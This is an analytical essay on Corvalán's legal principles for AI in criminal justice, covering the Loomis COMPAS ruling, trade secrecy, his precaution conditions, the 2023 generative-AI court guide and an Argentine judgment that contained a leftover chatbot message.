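Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

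Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the score relied on group data when he was entitled to an individual sentence, and that the score used gender. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it replied that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history in the COMPAS report, and could argue that the resulting score was wrong. This answers only part of his complaint, because a defendant who can correct the number of arrests on the form still cannot argue that COMPAS gives arrests too much weight without knowing what that weight is.

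The court did restrict how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report must also warn them that the formula is secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups and not individuals, that some studies have raised questions about how COMPAS scores minority defendants, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. Loomis lost largely because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

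These limits are closer to Corvalán's position than the result suggests. He wants to exclude the unexplained score, while the court admits it and requires the judge to have sufficient reasons without it. But a judge can easily say afterwards that the score made no difference, and an appeal court can hardly test this. Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that her own court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, then repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers.

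The two American examples also don't concern parole, the decision Corvalán has in mind. Loomis was about sentencing, and ProPublica studied scores used before trial and discarded those from parole and probation. Corvalán's case against using COMPAS for parole therefore depends more on the legal argument than on the Florida numbers.

### Trade secrets and the American Convention

Corvalán accepts trade secrecy for software that handles online sales or advertising, but holds that a company cannot invoke it where human dignity is at stake. He relies on article 13(2)(a) of the Convention, which forbids prior censorship but lets states impose liability afterwards for what people express, if a law provides for it and it is necessary to protect the rights or reputation of others. He seems to take from this that other people's rights can outweigh a company's interest in secrecy. But the provision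 is about punishing speech, while any wrong by Northpointe lies in withholding information.

Even the right to receive information, in article 13(1), only partly applies. The Inter-American Court ruled in *Claude Reyes v. Chile* (2006) that this right covers information held by the state, but a private company holds the COMPAS formula.

Article 8 supports him much better. It grants the right to a hearing with due guarantees, and in *Apitz Barbera v. Venezuela* (2008) the Inter-American Court included the duty to give reasons among those guarantees. Article 25 adds the right to an effective remedy before a court, which is of little use if the appeal judge cannot examine how the score was produced. Article 24, on equal protection of the law, is the natural basis for a complaint about racial disparities. Such a complaint may not require access to the formula, since ProPublica found the disparity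 from scores and court records.

None of these articles clearly requires a company to publish its code. Serventich (2022), in *Inteligencia artificial en el proceso penal*, discusses an alternative from the Argentine author Polansky, who would let experts audit such tools while the code stays secret, because reading code does not guarantee understanding it. Serventich, a lawyer in the Buenos Aires prosecution service, thinks it is too early for that. She argues that, under the right of defence in article 18 of the Argentine Constitution, the accused must be able to have an expert challenge the program. She would prefer public bodies to build the tools, so that no company has a secret to protect.

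Serventich is nonetheless more favourable to risk scores than Corvalán. Judges who decide on detention before trial often have little evidence and rely on intuition, and she expects a transparent tool to make fewer mistakes than a judge and to have biases that are easier to find. She compares the score with what judges actually do under pressure, whereas Corvalán compares it with a properly reasoned judgment. Her comparison is fairer to the technology, but it supports only tools that are open to inspection, which COMPAS is not.

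### The debate in 2025 and 2026

The argument about COMPAS has changed little. *Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, a Third Bit blog post from May 2026, still explains the case using ProPublica's findings on false alarms. In Latin America, the same worries now extend to other tools. Serna (2025), in a Colombian law journal, lists transparency, algorithmic bias, privacy and hallucinations (invented answers) as concerns about AI in criminal law. He notes that Colombian judges already use AI informally.

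Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It classes other tools that help the authorities assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk, and these will be subject to requirements such as documentation and human oversight. Corvalán's rule is stricter for parole, because it would exclude an unexplained score even when a judge also considers other evidence.

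## Corvalán's legal principles for AI, from 2017 to generative AI

The 2018 article that criticizes COMPAS ends with a list of legal principles for AI. Corvalán wants lawmakers to adopt them before harm occurs. He argues that the law normally reacts late, and that in the case of the internet, people suffered many violations of their rights before the law responded.

He links the principles to three new concepts derived from his idea of digital dignity: algorithmic dignity, algorithmic identity and algorithmic vulnerability. He names them but leaves the explanation to later publications. *Tratado de Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho* (Corvalán, 2021), a treatise he directed, includes a comparison between a European Parliament study of data protection and AI and his own book on human digital profiles, so he may have pursued identity mainly as a data protection question. The three concepts add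 little to the 2018 article, and every principle would still make sense without them.

### The six principles

| Principle | What it requires | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and precaution | Action before harm occurs, and no use of AI that meets certain conditions where basic rights are at stake | Anyone who wants to use such AI |
| Algorithmic self-determination | Protection of people's freedom to choose and to know, and limits on personal data (necessity, purpose, proportionality, relevance) | States and the international community |
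| Transparency and validator impartiality | An understandable explanation of the criteria behind a result, and validation by people who did not build the system | Those who design, develop or use AI that affects basic rights; public authorities must take part in validation |
| Traceability | A step-by-step account of the technical operations, from start to finish | No one in particular; it applies "as a rule" |
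| Maximum access to algorithmic information | The fullest possible access to how a system processes information | Public bodies, their contractors, and private bodies that use AI for public purposes or with public funds |
| Non-discrimination | No biases or distinctions by race, sex, language, religion, opinion, economic position and similar grounds | Those who design AI or put it into use |

Transparency and traceability are hard to distinguish. Suppose a hospital program ranks patients for surgery. Transparency requires that a doctor can learn which criteria, such as age or blood pressure, put one patient ahead of another. Traceability, taken literally, requires only that an engineer can replay the program's operations. This is possible even for a neural network, software that learns by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights, but a record of every multiplication would not show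 why a patient came first. Since Corvalán says that neural networks cannot be traced, by traceability he must mean that a person can follow the steps, in which case the two principles largely overlap.

Self-determination has a different weakness. Corvalán worries that AI increasingly stands between people and the information they use to decide, but his specific rules are about personal data. A system could comply with all of them and still steer people's choices, for example by showing everyone the same slanted list of options.

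Maximum access is probably the hardest principle for governments to meet, because an office that buys an AI service cannot give access to what the supplier keeps secret. Corvalán's own office in Buenos Aires has this problem with ChatGPT.

### When AI may not be used

Prevention deals with risks that someone has verified, and precaution with risks that are only potential. Corvalán takes precaution from environmental law and applies it when there is no scientific certainty that a risk is absent. On its own this would stop almost any technology, since nobody can prove that a risk is absent. Four conditions make the principle usable. Where AI affects health, liberty, equality or security, he would forbid it if

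- its source code is closed, or it is a black box, so that nobody can work out how it gets from input to result;
- it lacks algorithmic traceability;
- nobody can guarantee an off switch or another safe way to contain it;
- at any stage of design, development or use, it turns out to rely on distinctions that breach equality.

Corvalán does not say whether one condition is enough to reject a system, but it must be, because he rejects COMPAS without suggesting that it would be hard to switch off.

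He compares the equality condition to a "suspect category", which in constitutional law is a ground of distinction, such as race, that courts presume unlawful unless the state has a very strong justification. On that reading, a program that diagnoses heart disease could consider sex if the disease appears differently in men and women. His separate principle of non-discrimination lists sex among the forbidden grounds and mentions no such justification, so it could forbid a program that the equality condition allows.

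### Catastrophic risk and human imperfection

Corvalán says much less about humans losing control of AI. He cites the Asilomar principles of 2017, which he attributes to more than 2,500 experts, including Stephen Hawking. As he quotes them, the principles call for planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of catastrophic and existential risks, and for strict safety and control measures for such risks. In the original, the strict measures are part of a separate principle about AI systems that improve or copy themselves, so his version is broader than what the experts endorsed.

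He then sets the question aside, calling it extremely complex and a matter for the medium and long term, and turns to how AI affects rights today. That is reasonable for a short article, but uncertain and perhaps irreversible harm is the standard case for precaution, and he does not apply his own principle to it. Only one of his conditions, the off switch, bears directly on loss of control. It covers AI that someone wants to use where basic rights are at stake, so it might not cover a company still testing a dangerous model in its laboratory. He also does not explain what would make a shutdown safe. An office that switches off a program for drafting legal opinions loses some time, but a hospital that switches off a program controlling its ventilators could kill patients.

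Corvalán ends the article by proposing a new fundamental right to "random and imperfect" human diversity. He writes that people are diverse, unpredictable and imperfect, and that automation could endanger these traits. He thinks this right could become the cornerstone of the age of AI, but he does not say who would owe what to whom. It might, for example, require a school that uses software to choose each child's best course of study to let the child choose a worse one. The right is poorly suited to officials, because a mother who sues for a housing subsidy gains nothing from a judge's randomness. Corvalán himself recommends Prometea partly because it can help judges treat like cases alike.

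By 2025 he sounded less worried. Cutral Co al Instante quotes him telling a summit on AI, energy and water in Neuquén that AI will change humans as we know them, and that it should make us better. He said rejecting it is "the worst thing we can do as a society". If AI does improve people, it will presumably remove some of the imperfection he wanted to protect. His criticism is of people who would refuse the technology altogether, which he never proposed in his principles. It doesn't show whether he would still apply the four conditions.

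### Checking a system before use

Corvalán wants the reasoning behind an AI system's results to be verified, validated and evaluated when the system affects life, liberty, safety or health. He explains only verification, which concerns how developers built the system. The system has to be consistent, complete, correct and free of redundancy, and human experts should simulate its process as far as possible to find discrepancies.

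These criteria suit software that applies written rules. For example, a program that checks whether appeals arrived on time is inconsistent if one rule allows ten days and another allows fifteen for the same appeal. It is incomplete if no rule covers an appeal filed on a public holiday. A neural network contains no such rules for an expert to read.

In software engineering, validation usually means checking that a system gives the right results for its purpose, for example by comparing its answers with experts' answers on new cases. Evaluation is the later step of judging whether the system is worth using in practice. The deadline program could pass validation but fail evaluation if staff needed longer to enter the dates than to check them by hand.

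The rule that validators must be impartial is sensible, since developers want a good result and may repeat their design mistakes in the tests. But Corvalán does not say who chooses and pays the validators. A testing firm that depends on developers' fees is not very independent, even if it wrote none of the code.

### Neural networks under a strict reading

Read strictly, the list bars neural networks from use in health, liberty and security. Corvalán writes that even when a developer is willing to open the code, no technical method can establish step by step how the most advanced systems reach a result, and he gives neural networks as the common example.

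The ban would cover some of the AI he admires. He opens the article with Google's translator, which scored 5.43 out of 6 in an English-to-Spanish test, against 5.55 for human translators. He quotes one of its designers saying that the method may be disconcerting but simply works. A public hospital that used the translator to talk to a patient would be using a black box in a matter of health. He also considers Siri a black box, although it is his model for voice assistants that could help people reach public services. He may have intended an exception for supporting tasks like these, but he does not state one.

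Corvalán mentions food and medicine laws to show that lawmakers have to understand what they regulate, but his comparison also suggests a possible solution. Regulators approve some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. Independent validators could test a neural network that reads X-rays in much the same way, using thousands of images from patients whose diagnosis is already known. However, Corvalán's text does not allow validation by results alone, since he wants validators to check the intermediate reasoning too.

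The ban is much easier to defend for decisions about liberty than for decisions about health. A patient mainly needs a correct diagnosis, and a good trial of the program is evidence that its diagnoses are right. But a prisoner who applies for parole is owed a reason for the decision, and showing that the program is usually right doesn't provide one.

### What changed with ChatGPT

Corvalán still saw the black box as a problem when generative AI arrived, but he softened the ban. In *Guía de directrices para el uso de ChatGPT e IA generativa*, a 2023 guide for courts from his university laboratory, Corvalán, Sánchez Caparrós and colleagues write that large language models deepen the problem. Outsiders do not know what data the company used for training or what restrictions it then imposed on the answers, and nobody knows, step by step, how the neural network gets from a question to an answer.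 This makes it difficult or sometimes impossible to justify a decision where the law requires reasons. The guide concludes that judges may use these systems only as assistants and may not delegate decisions to them.

In 2018 Corvalán excluded unexplained AI even from helping judges decide on parole. The guide accepts such help at any stage of a case and in any type of court. It lists drafting judgments, weighing legal principles and assessing evidence among the possible uses, and warns that the results may be wrong.

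He also relaxed his position on bias. Under the 2018 conditions, unlawful distinctions at any stage rule a system out. The guide acknowledges that language models can reproduce stereotypes, such as those about gender, and asks courts to train their staff and correct the models' answers. It describes ChatGPT as a product released with known defects so that society can adapt to it, which is nearly the opposite of precaution. It still recommends that courts proceed with "controlled and strictly supervised experimentation".

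A chatbot's draft can reasonably be treated differently from a COMPAS score because, unlike the score, it contains reasons, and the judge can check each of them against the file and the law. Those reasons may not explain why the model produced that outcome, but once the judge adopts them, the losing party can contest them on appeal.

This works less well for evidence. If a chatbot suggests that a witness is unreliable because she gave two different times, the judge can look up her statement. But if it leaves out a second witness who supports her, nothing in the draft will alert the judge. The guide's safeguards against such failures are human control before and after the system is used, training, and an impact assessment for each area of use. A person has to finish every document, and staff must not enter sensitive personal data.

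According to *Directrices de uso de la IA generativa de texto y ChatGPT* (Corvalán, Sánchez Caparrós and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version of the guide, the full text appears in the second edition of Corvalán's treatise. The softer position is therefore part of his main reference work, not just a quick reaction to a new product.

### Which courts took up his work

There is no sign that any law or court protocol adopted the 2018 principles, but Argentine courts have used his laboratory's later work. The clearest case is in the Patagonian province of Chubut, where the Superior Tribunal de Justicia's *Acuerdo Plenario N° 5435/2025* (2025) approved directives on generative AI for the province's courts and cited the 2023 guide among its grounds. The Poder Judicial de Mendoza's *Resultados Programa Piloto IA generativa* (2025) describes a pilot, using tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini, that aimed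 to extend tests by the laboratory and the federal board of provincial high courts.

Other courts have arrived at similar rules without any known link to Corvalán. La Pampa's highest court approved a protocol in October 2026, according to El Diario de La Pampa's *El STJ puso límites al uso de inteligencia artificial en la Justicia* (2026). Judges and officials there must verify what AI generates, protect confidential data and label documents they write with its help. The first two rules are obvious enough that most courts would probably come up with them on their own, so the similarity is poor evidence of his influence.

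Brazil has gone further towards something like maximum access. Böhmer and colleagues explain that Brazilian courts must register every AI system on a national platform, with its purpose, risk level, data sources and audit results. They must register high-risk systems before development starts. Such a register works for neural networks too, because it records facts that people can know even when they cannot follow a system's calculations.

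### The chatbot judgment in Esquel

A robbery case from Chubut can be used to test both versions of Corvalán's position, although he has not made this comparison himself. On 4 June 2025 a judge in Esquel sentenced a man to two years and six months in prison for a robbery in a flat, according to the appeal ruling of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel. The judgment still contained a message from a chatbot, which Giammalva (2026) quotes: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste."

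The appeal court annulled the conviction on 15 October 2025, according to CIJur's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), an entry in a legal database. A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that the court ordered a new trial before a different judge. The case then went to a further appeal. The decision on that appeal, the Poder Judicial del Chubut's *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, recounts that the Esquel court started from the leftover message and examined how far the judgment complied with the provincial directives of April 2025, which allow generative AI under a mandatory protocol.

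Under the 2018 conditions, the judge could not use the tool at all, however carefully he checked the text, because a man's liberty was at stake and the tool was presumably an ordinary chatbot that nobody can trace. Under the 2023 guide, the answer depends on what the judge did, which the leftover message is not enough to establish. He may have written point IV himself and asked the chatbot to tidy it up, which is close to a use the guide lists. Or the chatbot may have supplied the reasoning, in which case he delegated part of the decision. Either way, the guide requires a person to read the final text closely, and he did not.

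The difference matters to the convicted man, who has a right to have his case decided by the judge the law assigns to it. A court could settle the question if judges had to keep their instructions to the chatbot and the successive drafts. This traceability would be more modest than Corvalán's, since it would follow the judge's work rather than the network's, and it would be feasible with any chatbot.

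### How much human intervention is enough

In 2018 Corvalán asked how much human intervention an AI system's result needs to be legitimate and respect people's rights. The 2023 guide specifies who must decide but leaves the amount of intervention unclear, since "human control" could mean spending an hour on the file or glancing at it before signing.

Sánchez Vásquez and Toro-Valencia (2021), in *El derecho al control humano*, propose a right to human control over the design and development of AI to protect existing rights such as equality, privacy and due process. They want it in law because companies' voluntary declarations depend on the companies' interests. Their proposal would involve people earlier than the guide does. For PretorIA, the Colombian system that sorts *tutela* rulings, they ask how the software incorporates the Constitutional Court's criteria for selecting cases, such as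 the urgency of protecting a right. Staff who check individual results might never discover that the developers had left out one of those criteria.

The amount of human control has become a practical question in Río Negro, the province north of Chubut. BarilocheOpina's *Río Negro* (2026) reports that the province's administrative courts produced 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings (79%) with AI assistance in the first half of 2026. Judges there keep the final decision, so the arrangement seems compatible with the guide's ban on delegation, but the percentage does not show how closely they read the drafts.

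Reviewing all these rulings to the same standard would make little sense. In his 2018 article, Corvalán distinguishes between software that recommends music and software that helps decide on parole, and the same reasoning applies within a court. A judge could reasonably spend a few minutes on a draft that grants an extension of time, and far longer on one that sends someone to prison.
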